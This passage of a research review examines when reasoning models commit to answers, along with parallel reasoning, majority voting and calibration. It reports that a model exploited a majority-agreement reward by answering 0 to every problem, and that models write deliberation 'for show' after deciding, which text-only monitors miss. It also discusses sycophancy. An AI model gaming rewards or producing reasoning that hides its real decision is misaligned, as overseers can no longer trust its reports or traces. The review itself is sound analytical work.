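Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, leave out questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. In the remaining traces, they look for the sentence that raises the model's confidence most. In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the model tends to settle on its answer in a single step. The step came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through traces from Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and 43 to 68 per cent through those from gpt-oss-20b.

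Scalena and colleagues call the steps after a commitment point "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have little or no influence on the answer. By definition, the answer doesn't change after that point, but it also doesn't change when a check finds no mistake. Adding up a bill a second time is useful even if the total is the same, because the second addition could have revealed an error.

A better test is to change the text. Scalena and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems, altering some of the numbers by up to 5 and then forcing a new answer. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the original answer survived in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they altered a fifth of those after it. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. The earlier text clearly matters more, though the gap is probably somewhat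 inflated because the traces with early changes stopped at the boundary and had no later text that might have corrected them. The model was still using the later text, since more than a quarter of the answers changed when half of its numbers were altered.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compare activations with text directly. At each step of traces from nine open-weight models, they convert the activations into a probability for the correct answer and record whether it exceeds 0.3. They also check whether that answer has appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average, ranging from 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task to 91 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B on a logic task. In 58 per cent of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing while its activations hardly moved. Because the method tracks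 only the correct answer, it counts a model that has settled on a wrong one as uncommitted.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues tested whether difficulty explains some of this variation. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. They took easier questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad academic knowledge test that mostly requires recall, and harder ones from GPQA-Diamond. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer with a probe, with forced answering, and with a monitor that received only the text so far. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer, so it had less need to solve the question itself.

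On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up later. To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaged the gap between the slopes. A value near zero means the answer becomes clear in the text about as fast as it becomes readable by the probe or by forced answering.

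| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, the gap nearly disappeared for DeepSeek-R1, but about half of it remained for gpt-oss-120b, so difficulty explains only part of the gap. The measure compares slopes, not levels, so a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by the same amount throughout would score zero, even though the text was always behind.

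Whether a question is easy depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 reached high accuracy quickly. The probe for the distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

On one of the easier questions, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in one option was above 90 per cent from the first step and did not change. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. This is performative reasoning, and a monitor that read only the text would have missed the early decision. Boppana and colleagues attribute such text to training. An outcome reward favours correct answers, but gives a model no reason to be brief or to disclose its answer as soon as it has one. If they are right, performative reasoning does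 not require any intention to mislead.

On a question about the programming language Python, however, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90 per cent while the model was applying the rules of Python 2. At step 38 the model switched to Python 3, the version in the question, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another option. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90 per cent would have produced the wrong answer.

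If a model's deliberation can be for show, its expressions of doubt might be too. Boppana and colleagues took 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux and separated out the 215 in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent. Gemini labelled the turning points in each trace, which included backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations. There were 0.020 per step in the confident traces and 0.045 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points usually reflect real uncertainty. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the confident traces still had 2 turning points per hundred steps, against 4.5 in the others, so a single "Wait" is weak evidence that the model is in doubt.

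The positions of turning points in a trace also don't reliably show when the model's activations change, though the number of turning points in the whole trace may be informative. The researchers looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probability of the probe's leading answer and checked for turning points within ten steps. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, turning points were about twice as frequent after a jump as at other times, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, turning points tended to come before the jumps. These results changed substantially with different choices of window and threshold.

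### Premature confidence and flawed arguments

When a model settles on an answer early, the argument it then writes may not support that answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, looked for early commitment in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, forced several answers at each cut, and recorded the share that matched the model's final answer. To measure how consistently these shares rose, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the shares and the position in the trace. They counted a correlation below 0.4 as premature confidence.

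Another model, o3-mini, split each trace into statements and checked them against the question and one another. The table gives the average number of flaws o3-mini found per trace.

| Benchmark | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

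Prematurely confident traces had 2.8 times as many flaws as other traces on CSQA, but only about 1.1 times as many on GPQA and MuSR. Among CSQA traces with correct answers, with the threshold at 0.5, o3-mini found flaws in 12.5 per cent of the prematurely confident ones and 3.7 per cent of the others, so wrong answers do not account for the CSQA result. Differences between questions might account for some of the gap, because the comparison pools all the questions in a benchmark.

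The flaw counts depend on the monitor's accuracy, and the example Gai and colleagues give of the most common flaw, a final answer that contradicts the reasoning before it, raises doubts about that accuracy. James thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and the question asks which idea he might *not* like. The model writes that James would probably favour "control model" and then answers "manual". At every point where the trace was cut and an answer forced, at least 92 per cent of the answers had also been "manual". Gai and colleagues call the final answer a contradiction, but it is consistent with the words they quote, because James favouring the control model is a reason to reject that option. If o3-mini often misread negative questions in this way, it counted some flaws that were not there. A second monitor, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with o3-mini on whether a CSQA trace contained any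 flaw in 83.8 per cent of cases, although both monitors could misread a question in the same way.

The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on the order of the shares and ignores their size. A trajectory that rose from 0.90 to 1.00 in equal steps would have a correlation of 1 and count as gradual. Gai and colleagues' alternative score is more sensitive to size. It multiplies the shares at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the trace by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and adds the results. A higher score means earlier confidence.

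For a model that is nearly certain from the start, with shares of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, the score is

0.45 + 0.27 + 0.09 − 0.10 − 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.09.

For one that becomes confident gradually, with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, it is

0.05 + 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.06 − 0.27 − 0.50 = −0.68.

The weights add up to zero, so any flat trajectory scores 0, whether high or low. This matters little when the reference is the model's own final answer, because the last share is then close to 1 and a flat trajectory must be high. But when Gai and colleagues turn the score into a training penalty, they use the correct answer as the reference. A model that never finds the correct answer then has a share of 0 at every cut and scores 0, so it looks more prematurely confident than either example.

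Differences in accuracy complicate the finding that premature confidence is worse on hard problems. After ordinary training with an outcome reward, Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.276 on an easier version of an arithmetic puzzle and −0.018 on a harder one. It solved 79 per cent of the easier puzzles but only 19 per cent of the harder ones, so part of the rise in score may reflect how rarely it found the answer.

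### When an early answer is premature

A confidence trajectory shows when a model settled on an answer, but not whether it should have kept reasoning. On easy questions, settling immediately is usually right. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, the model kept 97 per cent of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68 per cent fewer tokens.

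Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-8B a question whose obvious answer is wrong. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car must be there. Even with its reasoning mode on, the model recommended walking in 85 to 100 per cent of sampled attempts, depending on the instructions that came with the question. In one trace, it considered walking speed, the weather and effort. It also mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash, but it didn't work out where the car was and never used the information in the question that showed the user had to drive.

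How early the model had settled on an answer is less clear. Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 traces, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. But it was also "walk" in five of the six traces that went on to recommend driving. The sample is small, but this tentatively suggests that the model initially favors walking and that longer reasoning occasionally changes its answer.

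*The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) examines wrong answers to questions about images. In 33.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors, the wrong option had taken a permanent lead by the midpoint of the trace. Before any reasoning, the right option was slightly ahead on average, with a probability of 0.285 against 0.268. After the first quarter of the trace, the wrong option led by a similar margin. Pan and colleagues then replaced the image with blank, blurred or unrelated ones. Compared with these replacements, the real image still raised the probability of the right option by 0.074 at the end of the trace, and that of the wrong option by only 0.015. The image therefore still favoured the right answer, but the written reasoning outweighed it. Pan and colleagues do not report how often the model settles by the midpoint when it answers correctly, so it may do so just as often.

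A wrong start can reduce a model's accuracy. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) define premature commitment as persisting with a provably wrong position for at least three steps. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 partly solved logic puzzles and replaced the correct opening moves with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 20.8 percentage points on Bridges, in which the player links numbered islands, and by 11.3 points on Undead, in which the player places monsters among mirrors. Because the researchers chose the wrong moves, the experiment measures how well the model recovers from mistakes, not how readily it makes them.

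### Agents that settle before they have the evidence

An agent is a model that acts in steps, such as searching for documents and reading them. It can settle on an answer before it has found the evidence. Suppose an agent has to find out whether two magazines were founded in the same country. If it assumes after one search that they were, it may spend its remaining searches confirming this and never open the document that would prove it wrong. Its trace would then contain nothing that contradicts the answer. A reviewer judging whether the agent committed too early therefore has to consider the evidence it could have gathered as well as the evidence it had.

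Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, look for signs of early commitment by comparing repeated runs. They had an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each. Many of these questions require facts from several documents. When activations at the fourth step were more similar across runs, the runs varied less in length (*r* = −0.35). Much of this is because runs that retrieve the same text have similar activations and behave alike. The association disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for overlap in the retrieved text.

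Similar activations did not indicate a correct answer either. The average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right, and 0.932 on 21 others that it nearly always got wrong, usually with the same answer each time. The difference was not statistically significant. Mehta and Datta therefore treat commitment as a sign that the agent has settled, which is not in itself a failure. They call commitment "premature" only when evidence that the agent missed or ignored would have led it to a different answer, and they did not directly observe such a case in their experiments.

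That distinction matters for reasoning traces in general. An agent that has read the right document should settle on an answer, because changing course after that can only waste effort or lose the answer. Changing course often doesn't guarantee success either, as the smallest model's results in the cyberattack task showed.

To make the agent more decisive, Mehta and Datta also told it at the third step to commit to a strategy before continuing. The length of the runs varied 28 per cent less with this instruction than with neutral text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8 per cent with the instruction, 90.2 per cent with the neutral text, and 92.3 per cent for the standard agent, which received neither.

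## Weighing several hypotheses in parallel

A model that settles on an answer early may never compare it with an alternative. Weighing several hypotheses in parallel can prevent this, but at least four different methods are called parallel reasoning. They differ in where the alternatives are and what selects among them.

| Method | Where the alternatives are | What chooses between them |
|---|---|---|
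| Tree of thoughts | Partial solutions stored by an outside program | The program, using the model's own scores |
| Voting over samples | Complete traces written independently | A count of the final answers |
| Trained parallel threads | Separate threads within one response | The model, once the threads are finished |
| Parallel weighing in one trace | Successive passages of the same text | The model, as it writes |

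On the question about the train's average speed, voting might collect 20 separate traces and count how many end in 45 and in 40. A model with trained threads could derive 45 in one thread and 40 in another, with neither thread able to read the other. In a single trace, the model has to write the case for one answer first, which may bias it toward that answer when it turns to the next. Separate threads and samples avoid this influence, but they all come from the same model and question, so a bias in either affects all of them.

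### Searching a tree from outside

In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary program runs the search and calls a language model at each step.

1. The model proposes several next steps for each partial solution.
2. The model evaluates each of the resulting partial solutions.
3. The program keeps the best *b* of them and discards the rest.
4. The program returns to the first step with those *b*, until the solutions are complete.

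A depth-first version follows the most promising partial solution until it is complete or its score falls below a threshold. The program then returns to an earlier point and tries the next candidate, so it does the backtracking for the model.

The main test was the Game of 24. This example starts with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each step combines two numbers and leaves the result for later steps. Three possible first steps appear here.

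| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

GPT-4 rated each set of remaining numbers three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program kept the best five sets. From 4, 4 and 10, the model can propose 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24. A model that writes from left to right and begins with "4 + 9" can no longer reach 24. About 60 per cent of GPT-4's ordinary attempts had failed after the first step.

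On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought, 9 per cent with a vote over 100 chains, and 74 per cent with the tree. When the program kept only one partial solution at each step, it still solved 45 per cent, so much of the gain came from comparing possible next steps before taking one. Keeping several partial solutions open added another 29 points. The tree uses far more computation than a single chain, but that can't explain the whole gain, because 100 ordinary chains included a right answer for only 49 per cent of the puzzles.

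These results predate reasoning models. QwQ-32B solved about three-quarters of Zeng and colleagues' Game of 24 puzzles with a simple vote and no outside search. The tree also depends on the model's own evaluations, so if GPT-4 wrongly rates the right branch as impossible, the program may discard it permanently. Judging whether three numbers can make 24 is easier than judging whether a user's claim is true.

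### Training a model to run threads

*Parallel-R1* (2025) criticizes tree of thoughts for relying on hand-written rules, and uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to branch on general mathematics problems. In *Native Parallel Reasoner*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to branch in three stages. First, they rewarded it for correct answers in a set format: a list of plans, a self-contained passage for each plan, and a closing comparison. The model still wrote the passages in sequence and could see the earlier ones. Next, they retrained it on its own correct, well-formatted responses, and blocked it from seeing the other passages while it wrote each one. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning again, this time with the model writing the passages simultaneously.

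Performance rose by up to 24.5 per cent across eight reasoning benchmarks, and responses were up to 4.6 times faster. Earlier systems had reverted to ordinary sequential text in more than 30 per cent of test cases.

Parallel threads do not always contain competing hypotheses. One thread could calculate a train's outward journey time while another calculates the return time, and the answer would need both. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls this subtask parallelism. In trial parallelism, the threads try alternative routes to the answer, and only one has to succeed. *Parason* argues that most earlier systems learned mainly subtask parallelism.

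Zhang and colleagues estimated how much reasoning consists of trials by examining responses to 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the steps that could have run in parallel, trials made up 65.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4, 76.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 50.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the proprietary models, they had to count from summaries of the reasoning. All nine models they studied had a lower share of trials on an easier collection of mathematics problems.

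These figures don't show how often a model weighs hypotheses against each other. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 has to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. It tries one expression after another and drops each one that fails until it finds 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. Those attempts could have run simultaneously, but the model never keeps two candidates open and compares them, so the trace shows backtracking.

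Parason runs such trials in separate threads and then gives the model the text of all of them, including the failures. It was about 1.7 times faster on average, with competitive accuracy. If failed branches bias what a model writes next, as Feng and colleagues argue, running them in parallel does not remove that bias.

Independence also has a drawback, because a thread cannot use information from another thread's dead end. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared two ways of using the same amount of computation in five open models. Chains that built on earlier attempts were more accurate than a vote over independent chains in 95.6 per cent of the configurations they tried.

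### Search without words

Cui and Ye studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model in which several candidate answers can be active before any text appears. The model passes its activations through the same group of layers repeatedly. Because it was trained with random numbers of passes, researchers can read off the answer it would give after any pass. Cui and Ye tracked the probability of each option over 30 passes on 260 four-option questions, each with the options in 25 different orders.

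The options began with roughly equal probabilities, and then one took the lead. Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row and another later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases. The new answer was correct in 52 per cent of them, and accuracy was 34 per cent higher than in the rest. If that difference is relative, accuracy without backtracking was about 39 per cent.

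In 72 per cent of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye interpret this as a quick match on surface similarity followed by a slower correction. But their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no cases in which the model abandoned the right answer. If they left such cases out, the reversals look more purposeful than they were.

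The experiment also varied the difficulty, and the probabilities took 54 per cent more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. This is good evidence that the model spends longer on harder choices. It is weaker evidence that the model weighs the options during that time, since roughly equal probabilities could also mean that it has not yet worked out much about any of them.

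The link between backtracking and accuracy is the opposite of the usual one in written traces, where wrong answers tend to come with more backtracking. This may be because a written dead end stays in the text and can influence everything after it. The studies also differ in their models and questions, and Cui and Ye did not compare repeated attempts at the same question.

### Forks and lost coverage

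Keeping hypotheses open helps only if the model produces different ones, and training can reduce that variety. Researchers measure the variety by coverage, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts are right, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 2 right answers in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. Training for reasoning often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@*k* for large *k*. The model is right more often on the first attempt, but it fails on some questions however many attempts it makes.

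In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trace this loss to "forks in the road", where several next steps look equally good and the training text takes one without showing why. In one of their puzzles, two chains of additions start from n = 10. One runs through m and k to h, and the other through l and j to x. The solver has to find x and can calculate either m or l first. Only l leads to x, and the training solutions went straight to l.

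The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 solutions of this kind. Pass@1 improved steadily, while pass@*k* for larger *k* rose and then fell. By the end of training, the models were very confident in whichever branch they chose, even when it was wrong.

When the training solutions worked backwards from x, there was no fork and coverage stayed almost perfect. It also stayed high when each forward solution began with a sentence that listed the variables the target depends on and named the branch to take. The puzzles were the same, so this is strong evidence that the unexplained choice caused the loss of coverage. But besides giving a reason, the added sentence requires a model to trace the route before committing to a branch, which is the search that the original solutions left out.

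The choice between prose and Python code had a similar effect in school mathematics. Half of the training solutions were in prose and half were in Python. Coverage fell sharply as training continued when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but only slightly when each problem came with both.

Forks can also affect whether a trace backtracks. The small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were trained on a mixture of linear and backtracking solutions, and the first word of a trace can determine which style follows. "Okay" tends to produce long traces with backtracking, and "To" tends to produce linear ones. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version reasoned linearly and answered 116. When the researchers made its trace start with "Okay", it worked out the sum in two ways and got the right answer, 146. Backtracking did not always help. The 1.5-billion-parameter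 Qwen version correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece in a trace that began with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki in one that began with "Okay".

Nguyen and colleagues infer that an early choice between linear reasoning and backtracking narrows coverage too, but they did not measure coverage in the distilled models. In the small models they trained on school mathematics, varying the first token of the solution recovered much of the lost coverage, so the models could still follow alternative routes after training. This worked better than making all sampling more random, but the advantage shrank with more training. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, pass@8 was 0.73 against 0.62 after one round of training, and 0.73 against 0.72 after eight.

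### When every sample has the same bias

Voting over samples, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer. It works well when the wrong answers vary and the right one is the most common. If a wrong answer is the most common, extra samples make the vote more likely to return it. For example, a model might answer 45 to the train question in 60 per cent of its traces and 40, the right answer, in the rest.

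| Traces in the vote | Chance that the vote returns 40 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states that voting removes random variation exponentially fast but not systematic bias. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, the chance of recovering the right answer therefore shrinks exponentially towards zero as votes are added. A user's mistaken suggestion can create such a bias, because every sample starts from the same prompt. If the suggestion sways 60 per cent of the traces, a vote over 25 of them will adopt it 85 per cent of the time.

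Reasoning can make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning modes on and off, so the parameters within each pair were identical. Each model answered every problem eight times. For a problem with *n* wrong answers, of which *n*ₐ give the particular answer *a*, the chance that two of them coincide is

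*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

If four of six wrong answers are 45 and the other two are 50, *C* is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. Turning reasoning on raised the average *C* in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. The effect remained when Althoubi kept only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode.

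Reasoning also made errors rarer, so voting did not become less useful overall. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 per cent. But on the problems that remained, agreement among the samples was a less reliable sign of whether the answer was wrong. Weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence did not significantly beat a plain count in any of 280 tests.

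A model's samples can therefore agree closely and still often be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which has no reasoning mode. In 77 per cent of the largest model's GPQA-Diamond results, at least 80 per cent of the 50 samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of these high-agreement results. Part of the agreement came from an option's position in the list. Newer models make fewer errors but still repeat them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a vote over five samples corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers to 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test.

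Some of this agreement can arise without a general bias. On multiple-choice questions, *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) attributes much of it to a model's preference for one option on the particular question, though the analysis does not identify the source of that preference. On open-ended questions, wrong answers clustered more than such preferences could explain.

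Polling different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Letting models read each other's answers may also bias them. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which sycophancy between debating models made them agree too early and answer less accurately than a single model.

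### Tests against the safety failures

Few experiments directly test whether weighing hypotheses reduces sycophancy, reward hacking or overconfidence. The work on trained threads mostly reports accuracy and speed. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* that pooling 32 parallel answers made Qwen3-8B less overconfident on tasks with many correct solutions.

The closest test for sycophancy comes from Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*. They asked six models 500 contested yes-or-no questions and added a remark that the claim was, or was not, true. Their score is

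*S* = log₁₀ [P(yes | the user leans yes) / P(yes | the user leans no)].

A model that outputs "yes" 80 per cent of the time when the user leans yes, and 40 per cent when the user leans no, scores 0.30. A score of zero means the user's leaning makes no difference.

Bhalla and Gligorić then gave the models ten worked examples of a five-step comparison. The model notes what the user suggests, considers the answer under the opposite suggestion, reasons from general knowledge, states the answer it would give without the user's remark, and makes a final choice. The examples brought most models' scores close to zero. When users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Gemma 3 4B responded least to the examples, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users, did so more strongly. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic worked less well and made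 some models worse.

This result is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of considering both sides. The models had to answer in a single token without the five steps, whereas with the steps they could write out some reasoning and also had ten examples and an explicit step for ignoring the user. Any of these differences might account for the improvement, and the experiment did not test equally long reasoning that left out the opposite suggestion. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the test cannot show whether the method helps a model keep to a correct answer under pressure.

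There appears to be no comparable test for reward hacking, but there is evidence that models can exploit a reward for agreement among their samples. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for matching the majority of its own answers. After extended training, the reward suddenly rose while accuracy on new problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B exploited the same kind of reward on science questions by giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its reasoning but then answered 0, which earned the full reward because every other sample had also answered 0.

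## Search shape and overconfidence

Two lines of evidence on overconfidence seem to conflict. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and backtracking from a model's traces, its stated confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. Other researchers found that models became more overconfident when allowed to think for longer. The two groups measured different things, which explains part of the conflict.

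### Three measures of calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It assigns 95 per cent confidence to eight answers, five of which are right, and 65 per cent to the other two, one of which is right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's confidence with its accuracy. If bin *b* holds *n*ᵦ of the *n* answers,

ECE = Σᵦ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|.

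In the example, this is 0.8 × |0.625 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.5 − 0.65| = 0.26 + 0.03 = 0.29.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

The example scores 0.33, and lower is better for both measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 5 pairs and ties in 16, so the AUROC is (5 + 8)/24, or 0.54, compared with 0.50 expected by chance.

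A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If this model had given all ten answers 60 per cent confidence, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.24, but its AUROC would be 0.50, so its confidence wouldn't help find the errors. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score because a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true estimate, and because ECE depends on the choice of bins. They also report the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.89 − 0.60 = 0.29 with the model's original confidences. ECE can't be smaller than this gap, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another in the gap but not in ECE.

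### Reasoning models against their counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall, and the other four contain academic multiple-choice questions. The prompt told the models to reason about the question, then reason about their confidence, and then choose one of ten confidence levels. Three of the reasoning models rarely reasoned about their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them do it.

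The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were about equally accurate, at 73 and 72 per cent, but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. The non-reasoning model chose one of the two highest confidence levels for more than 80 per cent of the questions. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the advantage, because on NonambigQA the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart, at 57 per cent against 64, and still had the lower ECE.

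The count of 33 is slightly too high. It excludes three cases in which the non-reasoning model had the better AUROC, but the full results contain another exception on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE (0.105) than its non-reasoning counterpart (0.094).

The most tightly controlled comparison tests Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, but the main tables print the same figures for Qwen3's reasoning mode as for QwQ, a different model, on every dataset. This is probably a copying error. The finding does not depend on those rows, because a follow-up test, in which models chose a confidence level described only in words, has separate figures for Qwen3. In that test, reasoning lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

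The format of the confidence rating matters more. When the models gave a bare number instead of choosing a level, three of the four reasoning models tested had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) on NonambigQA than their non-reasoning counterparts. All four still had a higher AUROC, which means their confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Yoon and colleagues also measured how calibration changed over the trace. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level at each cut. They used only the factual questions, on which accuracy stays fairly stable. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily on every measure except Qwen3's ECE. The non-reasoning models' calibration had no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

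### Removing the alternatives

To find out which parts of the text produced the steady improvement, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. They used GPT-4.1 for the more complicated edits. In one version it removed phrases of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe", and in another it removed alternatives, revisions and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

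| What the model had before it answered | ECE, TriviaQA | Brier, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace, including reasoning about confidence | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.195 |
| Trace without the reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 | 0.187 |
| The same, without phrases of doubt | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 0.262 |
| The same, without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 | 0.341 |
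| No trace | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning traces raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no trace, but hardly changed accuracy. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this part of the reasoning contributes most to calibration.

The edited traces also lacked the reasoning about confidence, so 0.063 is a fairer starting point than 0.042. The increase is still large, but the editing removed more than the shape of the search. In the published example, the model works out which country awards the Order of the Elephant. The original trace has about 250 words, covers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and includes several statements that the model is not certain of Denmark. The edited version has about 60 words and leaves out the other countries and all expressions of doubt.

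Removing only the phrases of doubt, while keeping the alternatives, raised the ECE from 0.063 to 0.109, almost half of the full increase. The model may simply match its confidence to the tone of the text it has just read. The effect of length is also unknown, because the researchers did not shorten traces by the same amount in some other way. The edited traces were as bad as no trace on ECE, but they were still clearly better on the Brier score and AUROC.

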